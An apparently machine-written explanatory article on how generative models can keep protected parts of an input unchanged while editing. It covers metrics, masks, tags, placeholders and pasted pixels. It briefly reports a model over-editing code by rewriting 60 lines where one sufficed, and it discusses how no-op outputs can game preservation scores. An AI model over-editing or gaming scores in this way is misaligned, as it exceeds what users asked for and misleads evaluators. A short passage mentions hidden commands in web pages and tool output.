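# Teaching generative models which parts of an input must not change

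## What it means to protect part of an input

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or computer code in answer to a request. People also use them to edit existing work by asking for one part of it to change. They nearly always want the rest to stay the same, though they usually don't say so. Researchers now study this second, unspoken request in its own right, for prose, photographs, video, office files and software.

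Take a short listing from an online shop.

> Fell steel bottle, 750 ml. Now £24.00, was £32.00. Keeps drinks cold for up to 24 hours.
>
> "Two winters on my bike and the lid has never leaked." Maria T., customer
>
> Photo: the bottle on a white table, logo to the front

Behind the page sit a few lines of code that work out the discount:

```
RATE = 0.25

def sale_price(old_price):
    return round(old_price * (1 - RATE), 2)
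```

The owner asks a model to make the listing livelier and to show the bottle outdoors.

Protected elements are the parts of the input that the output must keep. Here they are the two prices, Maria's sentence, the bottle with its logo, and the function. Free content is everything the model may change to carry out the request, such as the white table and most of the description. The phrase "up to 24 hours" is partly protected, because the owner would accept new wording but not a stronger promise.

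A requested edit can also require dependent changes, which nobody asks for explicitly. A bottle on a mountain path needs a shadow on the ground, and its steel should reflect sky instead of a white studio. In code, if the owner had asked to rename `RATE` on the first line, the last line would have to change too, or the program would crash.

Over-editing means changing anything beyond what was requested and what must change as a result. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (Chiranjeev, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which an image editor was told to remove a teddy bear and also removed the child. The paper lists two other failures, incomplete edits and edits in the wrong place.

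### Three standards of sameness

Keeping part of an input the same can mean at least three things. Exact preservation requires the protected part to come out identical, character for character or pixel for pixel. Preservation of meaning allows its form to change as long as what it asserts, computes or depicts stays the same. Visual preservation, which applies to pictures, allows the pixels to differ as long as a person comparing the two versions would see no difference in the protected part.

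A price must keep its exact digits and its role in the sentence. Changing "Now £24.00, was £32.00" to "Now £32.00, was £24.00" preserves both strings but turns a discount into a price increase. A quotation must also be exact, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's own words. "The lid never leaks" is a fair paraphrase of what Maria said, but it would be false to present it as a quotation.

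The right standard for the logo depends on the edit. If the photograph stays as it is, the logo's pixels can stay the same too. If the edit puts the bottle in afternoon sun, almost every pixel on the label should change, so requiring identical pixels would rule out the edit the owner wants. The letters, shapes and proportions must still look the same, allowing for the light.

The difference between preserving pixels and preserving appearance can be measured. *DuET* (2026), a paper on image editing, compares 35 configurations of one editor, FLUX2-Klein 4B, on two scores for the regions that should not change. One is SSIM, which measures how closely the local brightness and contrast of two images match and equals 1 for identical images. The other is a GPT model's rating, from 0 to 10, of whether the unedited content looks unchanged. SSIM could fall from about 0.815 to about 0.786 without lowering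 the GPT model's rating. However, a brand manager might be stricter than the model about a bent letter.

The natural standard for a function is that it returns the same result for every input. But tests try only some inputs, and somebody has to read the new code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a bug that can be repaired by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and data cleaning. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair, but a reviewer has to check 60 lines instead of one. So a function should usually keep the same computation where the request touches it and the same text everywhere else. The owner's request does not touch the discount code, so the exact standard applies there.

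### Why models regenerate what they should keep

A person editing in a word processor changes some sentences and leaves the rest in place, but a generative model asked for a whole new version ordinarily produces all of it, including the parts that should match the old one.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. When a model rewrites the listing, it therefore writes "£24.00" afresh. The original price is in the text the model reads, which makes the right tokens very probable but not certain.

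Small error rates per token add up over long passages. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, and we assume for simplicity that errors are independent, it will copy a 20-token quotation exactly about 98% of the time (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98) and a 2,000-token code file about 14% of the time.

Many image editors work by denoising. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to run the process backwards, from noise to picture; *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, both set out the method. A common recent version, flow matching, blends picture and noise along a straight line. Alimohammadi, Izadpanah and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, write the blend as

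z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

where x₀ is the clean picture, x₁ is pure noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. The model sees the blend and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which gives the direction between picture and noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predictions back to t = 0.

(In practice x₀ is a compressed code for the picture. That matters below.)

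In an editor of this type, the network uses the original photograph as a condition, meaning extra information that it receives at every step, rather than altering the photograph itself. *CrossEdit* (Chen, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for editing images, sound and video that starts each output from pure noise and reaches the result in 50 steps. Two separate weights control how strongly the original and the instruction steer each step, so developers have to choose how faithful the output should be to the input.

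The compression itself also loses detail. CrossEdit reduces a 512 by 512 pixel picture, which has 786,432 colour values, to a 32 by 32 grid with 48 numbers in each cell, or 49,152 numbers in total. This can degrade small print on a label before any editing begins.

Developers of commercial systems acknowledge this limit. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to paste the approved edit into the original image when part of the original must stay identical. For the preceding generation of models, even a mask, which marks the pixels that may change, is only guidance, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide warns that the models may not follow its exact shape.

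### How training can favour preservation

Work on preservation often uses two kinds of further training. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. Jurafsky and Martin describe SFT for language models as training on instructions paired with appropriate responses. For editing, each example contains an input, a request and a good edit. Zhu and colleagues made their examples by damaging 4,141 working programs in one to ten small places each, then trained the model to imitate the minimal repairs.

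Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with scores instead of answers to imitate. The model produces several outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the same study, the model wrote 16 repairs for each damaged program. Each repair scored −0.2 if it failed the tests and 0.1 − e if it passed, where e is its excess edit distance.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count it in tokens, divide by the length of the longer program, and subtract the distance that the minimal repair needs. The remainder is the excess, e. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.4 scores −0.3, which is worse than not fixing the bug.

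The test matters as much as the penalty on size. Counted from the damaged program, the smallest possible edit is no edit.

### Why preservation needs a second score

A no-op, an output identical to its input, gets a perfect score on any measure of preservation alone, even though it does nothing that was asked. *ComplexBench-Edit* (2025), a benchmark for image editing, points out that a model that returns the original image gets the best possible score, zero, when pixel distance is measured over the whole image. The benchmark therefore excludes the edited regions from the calculation, so that correct edits no longer count as damage. A no-op still has a distance of zero in the remaining regions, however, so it still ties for the best score.

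Scoring only whether the output fulfils the request has the opposite problem, since generating everything anew is often the easiest way to satisfy an instruction. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) reports that existing image metrics favour results that change too much or too little. Evaluators have to account for both preservation and the requested change, and they combine the two in several ways.

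One way to measure preservation is to count only edits that succeed. Zhu and colleagues compute edit size over repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for returning a program that is still broken. However, this measure can favor a model that repairs fewer programs. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on kinds of bug that its training had not included. After SFT, its repairs had an average excess distance of −0.008, meaning they were slightly smaller than the reference repairs. After RL, the average was 0.050. But the SFT model repaired only 45.8% of the programs, while the RL model repaired 78.2%, so the success rate should be reported with edit size.

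*LiveWorkspace* (2026), on editing web pages, uses a stricter criterion that counts an edit as successful only if the right element changed and no other copy of that element did. If a page has six identical "Buy" buttons and the request is to change the third, a model that changes both the third and the fourth gets 0.8 on the paper's preservation score, because it left four of the other five buttons alone, but zero for success.

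*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) applies the same all-or-nothing rule to office files, so an output that fails any required check fails entirely. The rule is useful because the partial scores, which the benchmark keeps for diagnosis, can be high even when a file is damaged. Easy tasks give 70 of 100 points for the requested change and 10 for preserving other content, so a file with the right change and damage elsewhere could still score 90.

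Other evaluators score instruction-following and preservation separately. *DuET* does this, and its settings that follow the instruction more often also preserve less of the input. Separate scores make this trade-off visible, but they don't determine which of two editors is better when each leads on one score. *DuET* therefore sets a minimum for preservation, treating any setting that keeps SSIM above 0.786 and the judge's score above 7.61 as good enough, and looks for better instruction-following among those.

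A single ranking needs a single number, and the harmonic mean is a popular way to get one. Chen and colleagues ask a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate each output from 1 to 5 on instruction-following and from 1 to 5 on consistency with the input. The judge also rates the untouched input on instruction-following. Gain, g, is the share of the available improvement that the edit achieved:

g = (output's rating − input's rating) / (5 − input's rating)

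with negative values set to zero. Consistency, c, is its rating minus 1, divided by 4. The final score is 2gc / (g + c).

Suppose the judge gives the bottle's original photograph a 2 for the request to show it outdoors. Three invented outputs would score as follows.

| Output | Instruction rating | Consistency rating | g | c | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
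| New scene, different bottle | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| New scene, bottle nearly right | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A no-op gets half marks under an ordinary average. But the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a near-zero score on the other.

Subtracting the input's own rating is a large part of what stops the metric from rewarding a system that returns the input unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' test on 100 film clips, the untouched videos averaged 2.81 for instruction-following and 3.97 for consistency. Rescaling both averages in the same simple way, without the subtraction, gives a harmonic mean of about 0.56. CrossEdit, which ranked first under the real metric, would score about 0.53 for its video on that calculation, below a copy of the input.

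The score still depends on the judge. Gemini gave at most 4 for consistency, even to clips byte-identical to the input, which puts the practical ceiling near 0.86. A second judge, Qwen3-Omni, gave unedited clips full consistency and spread its scores two to three times as widely. The two judges mostly ranked the systems in the same order, but their scores are not directly comparable.

Sometimes the input already satisfies the instruction, and the model should change nothing. The formula would then divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues set the gain to 1 if consistency is at least 4 and to 0 otherwise.

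Any graded score suits some protected elements better than others. A bottle that is nearly right may be good enough for the shop's page, but one wrong digit in a four-digit price makes the whole price wrong. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore safer for prices and quotations.

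## How protected content is specified

A model that edits the listing needs to know that the price must stay the same, and so does an evaluator that applies an all-or-nothing rule to the price. The owner could indicate what to protect in many ways, from painting over part of the photograph to saying nothing and leaving it to be inferred. Explicit methods are usually easier for software to enforce, but they cover less of what people care about.

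### Masks

A mask for the bottle's photograph is a second image of the same size. In the simplest kind, each pixel's value means either "change" or "keep". A soft mask also has values in between, so that an edit fades out towards its border. Masks are the most precise method because the owner can protect the logo to the pixel. A program can also check afterwards whether any protected pixel changed.

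A mask protects locations in an image, but the owner mostly cares about objects. If the bottle stays in place while the table becomes a mountain path, a mask around the bottle will preserve its outline and label. If the owner also wants the bottle smaller and further to the left, a mask on the old photograph can't show which pixels of the new one must match it. A binary mask also requires protected pixels to stay identical, which is wrong whenever the lighting changes. If the mask protects only the logo, the logo keeps its studio lighting while the metal around it is sunlit.

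Some programs repaint the white areas of a mask and others the black or transparent ones, so a mask made for one tool can protect exactly the wrong area in another. Masks can also lose detail. Each cell in CrossEdit's compressed grid stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A mask applied to such a grid could not follow a border that cuts through a block, and the small print on a label may be less than 16 pixels high. Drawing masks is also slow, and many editors now infer the region from the instruction instead, so the program is again guessing which area to protect.

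### Tags and attributes

HTML, the language of web pages, has an attribute for text that translation software should leave alone:

```
<p><span translate="no">Fell</span> steel bottle, 750 ml.</p>
```

Without this setting, a translation program might mistake the brand name for the past tense of "fall". The setting applies to everything inside the element unless an inner element switches translation back on.

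XLIFF, a file format that translation agencies use to exchange work, has a yes-or-no attribute for whether text should be translated. For codes inside a sentence, such as the start of bold type or a slot for a customer's name, recent versions also have separate settings for whether a translator may delete, copy or reorder them. These settings could be useful for ordinary content too. For example, a ban on reordering would stop anyone from swapping two prices in a product listing, while marking both prices "do not translate" would not.

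A tag also doesn't specify which kinds of change it forbids. Suppose the owner marked "Fell" so that nobody would translate it, and now wants the English text shortened. If a model replaces "Fell steel bottle" with "this bottle", it has removed the brand name without translating it. Keeping a name unchanged can also conflict with grammar. In Polish or Finnish, names take different endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a translator who may not change the name has to word the sentence so that the name is grammatical as it stands.

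A conventional translation program can remove the marked text before translating, whereas a language model receives the tags as more text. The model will usually leave the marked words unchanged, but it may translate them, move the closing tag or drop both tags. Some systems therefore replace the protected text with a placeholder, so that the model never handles it. An owner who copies the text from the finished page into a chat window can also lose the tags, because browsers don't display them.

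### Protected regions in code

Programmers needed protected regions long before language models could write code. A code generator is a conventional program that writes routine code from a description, and programmers then add their own lines to the result. Running the generator again would erase those lines. STM32CubeMX, which generates start-up code for a family of small processors, solves the problem with pairs of comments:

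```
/* USER CODE BEGIN 2 */
start_pump();
/* USER CODE END 2 */
```

When the generator runs again, it copies whatever is between the two comments and rewrites the rest. Code is therefore unprotected by default, and the generator deletes a line that a programmer typed just below the second comment.

Other comments look similar but mean something else. Generated Go files carry a comment ending in "DO NOT EDIT" because the generator's next run will overwrite any change. A programmer who wants different code has to change the generator's input. The comment `# fmt: off` stops Black, a Python code formatter, from reformatting the lines below it, but anyone may still change what those lines do. A model needs to have learned these conventions to distinguish a ban on changing the code from a ban on changing its layout.

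Even a region that everyone understands protects only the text inside it. If the owner puts such comments around `sale_price` and a model then changes `RATE`, just above, from 0.25 to 0.5, the function's text stays the same but the bottle now sells for £16. A model that rewrites a whole file can also omit the comments, and nothing looks wrong until the generator next runs and deletes the programmer's lines.

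### Plain instructions

The owner can specify protected content in plain language, and an instruction such as "Keep the prices and the quote as they are" takes a few seconds to type. Plain language can also protect things that no tag could enclose, such as the tone, the strength of the claim "up to 24 hours", or the bottle wherever it appears in the new picture.

The drawback is ambiguity. "Keep the prices" certainly covers the digits, but it is unclear whether the model may move them to the end, drop the pence, or add "save £8", which is true but not something the owner wrote. A list of protected items also suggests that everything else may be changed. If the owner names only the prices and the quote, the model may replace "750 ml" with "generously sized".

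If the owner asked in the first message for the quotation to stay unchanged, it also isn't obvious that the request still holds at the fifth edit. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells them to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies when they can't tell a follow-up from a change of subject. This is the safer assumption for protected content, because an owner will notice if a quotation wasn't changed when it should have been, but may not notice an unwanted change.

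An instruction makes the right output more likely but does not guarantee it. Zhu and colleagues tested how much an instruction helps with code models by adding a request to keep the original code.

### Standards that nobody states

When a request doesn't specify what must stay unchanged, the model has to infer both the protected elements and the standard for each. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) tested the inference of standards in isolation.

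Special-education teachers in Taiwan write an individual plan for each child, drawing partly on interviews with parents. Chen and Ou had models turn interview transcripts into such plans. Each concern in a plan has a `raw_quote` field meant for the parent's own words. Chen and Ou instructed the models to draw the concerns from those words but did not state that the models had to copy them exactly.

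A program counts a quotation as verbatim if it occurs in the transcript as one unbroken string, after removing spaces and standardising different encodings of the same character. The following results are for ten transcripts that Chen and Ou held back from training.

| Source of the quotations | Verbatim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations | 17 of 17 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
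| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| Breeze-7B, fine-tuned, free output | 21 of 24 | 87.5% |
| Breeze-7B, fine-tuned, constrained output | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |
| Breeze-7B, not fine-tuned, constrained output | 7 of 28 | 25.0% |

The sample is small, and the interviews are synthetic, written by GPT-5.4 itself. If each quotation were an independent trial, the 95% intervals would run from about 84% to 99% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 31% to 64% for GPT-5.4. Several quotations come from each interview, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The order of models with similar rates, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini, could easily be due to chance.

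Chen and Ou read the rates as a record of how each model understood the instruction. GPT-5.4's low scores don't show that it is unable to copy a sentence. If punctuation is ignored, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each match the transcript in 19 of 32 quotations (59.4%). The other 13 from each model differ in more than punctuation. The transcripts imitate speech, with fillers and self-corrections that a human note-taker might well tidy up but a lawyer or a journalist would keep. Both readings of "the parent's own words" are defensible, and the user can find out which one a model has followed only by comparing the quotations with the source. A school that switched from DeepSeek to GPT-5.4 would therefore get quotations that follow a different standard, even if it kept the same instruction.

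Breeze-7B, a small open model, learned to quote verbatim more often after fine-tuning on 582 examples, with no other instruction in the convention. Experts had reviewed and corrected 15 of the examples, making sure every quotation was verbatim, and a model generated the other 567 from those 15. With constrained output, the verbatim rate was 25.0% before fine-tuning and 81.0% after. On 55 further transcripts, a more reliable sample, the fine-tuned model copied 107 of 120 quotations exactly when its output was free and 90 of 103 when it was constrained. Roughly one quotation in nine was still inexact, which is a lot for a document that a school keeps on file.

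The constraint forces the output into the right form, with every required field present. It can ensure that `raw_quote` contains text, but not that the text is a quotation, as the untrained model's 25.0% shows. Scoring similarity of meaning wouldn't have exposed the problem either. When Chen and Ou compared each model's main quotation with the one the experts had chosen, Gemini scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model with constrained output, although it produced exact copies about half as often.

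The obvious remedy is to add a sentence to the instruction telling the model to copy word for word. Chen and Ou did not test this in any of their four ablations, each of which changed one part of the system.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that train general-purpose models try to set some of these defaults in writing. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI wants its models to grasp what people want instead of following instructions word for word. Nearly every editing request is a situation that the model's instructions don't fully address, and OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement when their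 instructions don't address a situation.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle in September 2025 that a model may act only within what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. OpenAI compares this to a consultant keeping to a scope of work. If a user asks for livelier copy and the model also repairs a discount function, the repair is outside that scope even if it is correct.

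The same update covered side effects, directing models to minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and disrupt as little as possible. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions expanded guidance on this in the newest version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that the principle was no longer a root-level rule, which no user can override, and that a user can now override it explicitly. For editing, though, the change seems reasonable, because an owner who wants everything rewritten should be able to say so.

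Whether over-editing counts as a side effect depends on where the edit happens. A model that rewrites too much in a chat reply leaves the owner's original unchanged, but an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a file editor, may overwrite the only copy. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The simplest way for an editing agent to control its effects is to save the new version under a new name.

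In the October 2025 version of these rules, instructions in quoted text, images and tool output carry no authority by default. This protects users from hostile commands hidden in a web page, but a "DO NOT EDIT" comment in a file that an agent opens reaches the model in the same way, so it has no authority by default either. That month OpenAI also clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A protection comment seems like a good candidate for this treatment, although an attacker could use one to stop an agent from fixing malicious code. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged in the newest version.

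The new Spec also discusses second-guessing people, which bears on edits to a user's own writing. In its example of an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but must not treat a prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a model correcting the grammar of such an email should leave it angry and mention any doubts separately.

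Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. For protected content, written rules let a user predict what a model should do in the cases they cover. Judgement may work better for a misspelt testimonial that no rule anticipated, but it gives the user less to check the result against. Both kinds of document describe only an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

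### When the protected content is itself the problem

Even a clear instruction to keep an element can lead to a bad result. In that case, the model can keep the element without comment, keep it and flag the problem, ask before continuing, or refuse.

Suppose an owner wants livelier copy but the same prices for a listing that contains a typing error: "Now £240.00, was £32.00". The discount code gives £24.00, and a model that silently substituted that price would probably be right. But if the owner had meant £24.50, the new price would look so plausible that nobody would check it, whereas £240.00 looks odd. Keeping £240.00 without comment follows the request literally and suits a program that feeds thousands of listings through a model and has nowhere to put remarks, but it leaves a mistake on the page that the model could have caught. For most requests, it is better to keep the price in the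 listing and add a sentence to the reply pointing out the error.

Asking first makes sense when the next step is hard to undo, such as sending the text to a printer. Otherwise it is a nuisance, because an owner who left an agent to work overnight returns to a question instead of a finished page. There is little reason to refuse to rewrite a bottle advertisement. But if a leaflet gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the model should withhold it until someone confirms the dose, because somebody may print the polished version without reading the accompanying note.

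Now suppose Maria wrote that the lid "has never leeked". Human editors disagree about whether to correct such an error. Book publishers often correct an obvious typing error in a quotation without comment, while news organisations tend to forbid any alteration. Maria would probably welcome the correction, and adding "[sic]" would make a happy customer look foolish in an advertisement. But a model that is allowed to correct errors must decide what counts as one, and it could easily mistake a dialect word or an unusual surname for an error. It also matters who made the mistake. Maria typed her own review, but the spelling in an interview transcript is the transcriber's, so correcting it changes nothing that the parent said. Chen and Ou's check would still count that correction as a failure. If the model keeps the error and mentions it, the owner can easily decide whether to correct it.

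Two protected elements can also contradict each other. Suppose the owner has protected both the listing and the code, and `RATE` is 0.20. The function then returns £25.60 for a £32.00 bottle, while the page lists £24.00. If the owner asks for livelier copy, the model can keep both and point out the mismatch, but if the owner asks for the page to take its price from the function, the model can't keep both.

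Sometimes the source of an instruction settles such a conflict. In the October 2025 Spec, an application's developer outranks its user, and a later instruction outranks an earlier one from the same source. So if the developer of the shop's software has forbidden changes to reviews, the owner can't have the model correct Maria's spelling. But ranking the sources can't settle which of two prices is right, so the model should ask. If nobody can answer, a sensible fallback is OpenAI's rule for instructions that a model can't fulfil, which is to say so explicitly and carry out the rest. The owner would get the new copy with the price line unchanged and a note explaining why.

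Dependent changes cause the most common conflicts, because people protect things without considering what else their request will change. Suppose the owner writes, "Raise the discount to 30% and keep the prices." The old price can stay at £32.00, but the sale price depends on the discount and should now be £22.40. Keeping it at £24.00 would advertise a discount that the shop isn't giving. The owner has protected a result instead of the figure used to calculate it. A model can reasonably change the sale price and report the change, or ask first if the page will go live immediately.

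Renaming is subtler. Suppose the owner wants `RATE`, which the function uses, to become `DISCOUNT`, but also wants the function left alone. The model could change the one word inside the function, which preserves its meaning but not its text. Or it could leave the function as it is and write this above it:

```
DISCOUNT = 0.25
RATE = DISCOUNT
```

The function still works and is unchanged character for character, but the old name remains in the code, which may defeat the purpose of renaming it. The extra line is the right choice if an auditor has approved the function's exact text. An owner who only meant "don't change what it does" would prefer the one-word edit, and can check it quickly if the model's response mentions it.

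## Bypassing the model: placeholders, pasted pixels and patches

The surest way to keep a protected element, such as a price, unchanged is to have ordinary software copy it from the input to the output while the model works on everything else. This avoids the small chance of the model miscopying each token. The method works for text, images and code, but in all three the output can still be wrong even if every protected character or pixel is unchanged.

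### Placeholders in text

A placeholder is a short code that stands in for a protected string while the model works. Here is the price line of the listing at each stage:

```
Original    Now £24.00, was £32.00.
Sent        Now {PRICE_1}, was {PRICE_2}.
Returned    Yours for {PRICE_1}, down from {PRICE_2}.
Restored    Yours for £24.00, down from £32.00.
```

A program first finds the prices, for instance by searching for a pound sign followed by digits, and stores each one in a table beside its placeholder. The model receives the second line and returns the third. If each placeholder occurs exactly once in the returned line, the program puts the prices back. This method can fail in three ways.

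| Failure | Model's output | After restoration | Does counting catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | `A lot of bottle for {PRICE_1}.` | A lot of bottle for £24.00. | Yes |
| Duplicated | `Only {PRICE_1}! Now {PRICE_1}, was {PRICE_2}.` | Only £24.00! Now £24.00, was £32.00. | Yes |
| Swapped | `Was {PRICE_1}, now {PRICE_2}.` | Was £24.00, now £32.00. | No |

People easily miss a dropped placeholder because the sentence can still read well. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026), a paper on teaching translation software, gives the invented example of "Delete {count} files?" becoming a fluent Catalan question about deleting the selected files, with no number in it. Software can easily detect this error. neokapi's *Placeholder Check*, a tool for translators, flags a placeholder as critical if it occurs fewer times in the translation than in the source, since a missing one can crash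 an application. Duplicates are often harmless, but detecting them requires checking for the exact number rather than a minimum.

Swapping the placeholders is the dangerous error, because the number of placeholders is still correct but the discount becomes a price rise. Translators have the same trouble with formatting tags. According to *Low-resource Information Extraction with the European Clinical Case Corpus* (2025), a missing tag is easy to find, but finding a tag around the wrong words involves translating those words back and allowing for synonyms.

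Descriptive names such as `{SALE_PRICE}` and `{OLD_PRICE}` may help, because with `{PRICE_1}` and `{PRICE_2}` the model has to infer from the sentence which price is which. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, chose descriptive placeholders for translating training data because they seemed easier to interpret in a model's output, but did not test this preference. A stronger remedy is to protect the whole phrase "Now £24.00, was £32.00" with one placeholder. The prices then can't change places, but the model can't improve the wording either. That seems acceptable for a shop, since this is the dullest line of the listing.

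*Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (2026) reverses the arrangement, so that a program supplies the fixed text and the model writes only what goes in the gaps. This would keep the two prices in order, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the model could still write "Was" before the first and "now" before the second.

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe a variant for a single value. The model writes the words before and after an application fee that it never sees, and a program inserts "CHF 250" between them. The program rejects any wording that contains a digit, which keeps out invented numbers unless they are spelled out, as in "two hundred francs". They have not measured how well this works. The nearest figures they give come from a hackathon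 entry that generated civil-protection alerts, and they did not rerun it. When a small model, Apertus v1.5 8B, filled slots that code had built, 99% of 120 alerts contained the official hazard term and all the facts word for word, compared with 45% when it translated freely. In that system, though, the model saw the facts, and code checked them afterwards.

They also describe a check that could catch a swap. A second model reads only the finished text and lists the facts in it, and a program compares these with the facts the text was meant to state. For the listing, it would list a sale price of £32.00, and the comparison would fail. In another hackathon entry, which covered 2,078 instructions, a second reader cut the share with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%. The reader has to be a different model or use a different prompt, or it may repeat the writer's mistake.

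### How well placeholders survive

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured this for a related task, hiding personal data from an outside model behind placeholders. Two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 synthetic UK documents. Across the 760 answers, the models altered 65 placeholders, but the software recognised and restored them all. The evaluation counted one placeholder as unrestored, which a manual check traced to an error in the evaluation itself.

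That result is less reassuring than it looks when the value is a price. A summary may properly leave out some placeholders, but the measure covers only those that appear in an answer, so it doesn't show how often a model drops one it should have kept. Given a different tool's prompt and Russian documents, Qwen left out every placeholder in 25 of 40 answers. The measure also doesn't show whether a value returned to the right place. In an early version of the software, a landlord and a tenant with the same surname shared a placeholder, so restoration could name the wrong person. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a privacy leak, because the user is unlikely to notice.

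Whether a damaged placeholder can be restored depends partly on how strictly the program reads the model's output. In one answer Gemma wrote 29 tags without their closing slash, and a strict program lost all 29, while a more tolerant one restored them. *PromptGraph* (2026), another privacy system, leaves rewritten placeholders unresolved because restoring the wrong one could reveal sensitive data. When a placeholder stands for a price, tolerance is reasonable if the number in the placeholder is intact. No program can fill a placeholder that the model has invented, such as `{PRICE_3}`, and it stays visible on the page unless something removes it.

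Hiding a value also hides information the model could have used. Neural translation systems were replacing numbers and amounts of money with placeholders as early as 2016 (*SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*). *Localizing Open-Ontology QA Semantic Parsers in a Day Using Machine Translation* (2020) reports that placeholders tend to lower translation quality because the real values give context. For example, without the two prices, a model can't determine whether to describe the saving as "a little less" or "half price".

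Placeholders work worst for names in inflected languages, because the restored word must take the grammatical form its sentence requires. *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021) trains a model to produce that form. Beskorovainyi's software uses an existing inflection tool and restored only about 95% of Russian name placeholders correctly. Most of the errors were wrong forms of surnames, such as the plural "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov".

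### Pasting the original pixels back

For images, the program lets the model generate a whole new picture and then copies the original over every part that should not change. With a mask M that is 1 where the picture may change and 0 where it may not, each pixel of the result is

result = M × generated + (1 − M) × original

Where M is 0, the generated pixel has no effect, so every protected pixel comes out identical if the program saves the result in a lossless format such as PNG. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Seamless Borders* that without this pasting step, editors that regenerate the whole picture can distort faces and lettering outside the mask.

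But pasting often leaves a visible seam. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*. The compression that most image models use shifts colours slightly, and the codes that a model generates differ from those of real photographs, which shifts the colours further. Nobody notices the shift in a wholly generated picture because it is the same everywhere. Pasting puts shifted pixels next to original ones, so the edge of the mask shows as a change in brightness or hue.

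Hou and colleagues measured the colour difference between pixels along the mask's edge and their neighbours. Four existing methods scored between 12.8 and 21.0. Their own method scored 8.5. For it, they retrained the compression on partly masked pictures and trained the generator to expect blending during denoising. The ideal score is above zero because neighbouring pixels differ in any photograph. A soft mask is a simpler remedy. If a pixel on the border has a brightness of 200 in the original and 180 in the new picture, M = 0.5 gives 190. This hides the seam, but the pixels in that strip no longer match the original exactly.

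Shadows are harder, because they fall outside the object that casts them. Suppose the owner wants to remove a glass that stands beside the bottle. A mask around the glass leaves its shadow in the protected area, so the program pastes the shadow back after removing the glass. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a test of object removal in video, finds that mask-based methods usually remove the object well but often leave its shadows and reflections. Wang and colleagues add that a leftover shadow can lead the model to draw the object again. A larger mask would help, but it isn't always clear where to draw it. *EffectErase* (2026) describes one failure in which a dog's shadow merges with its owner's.

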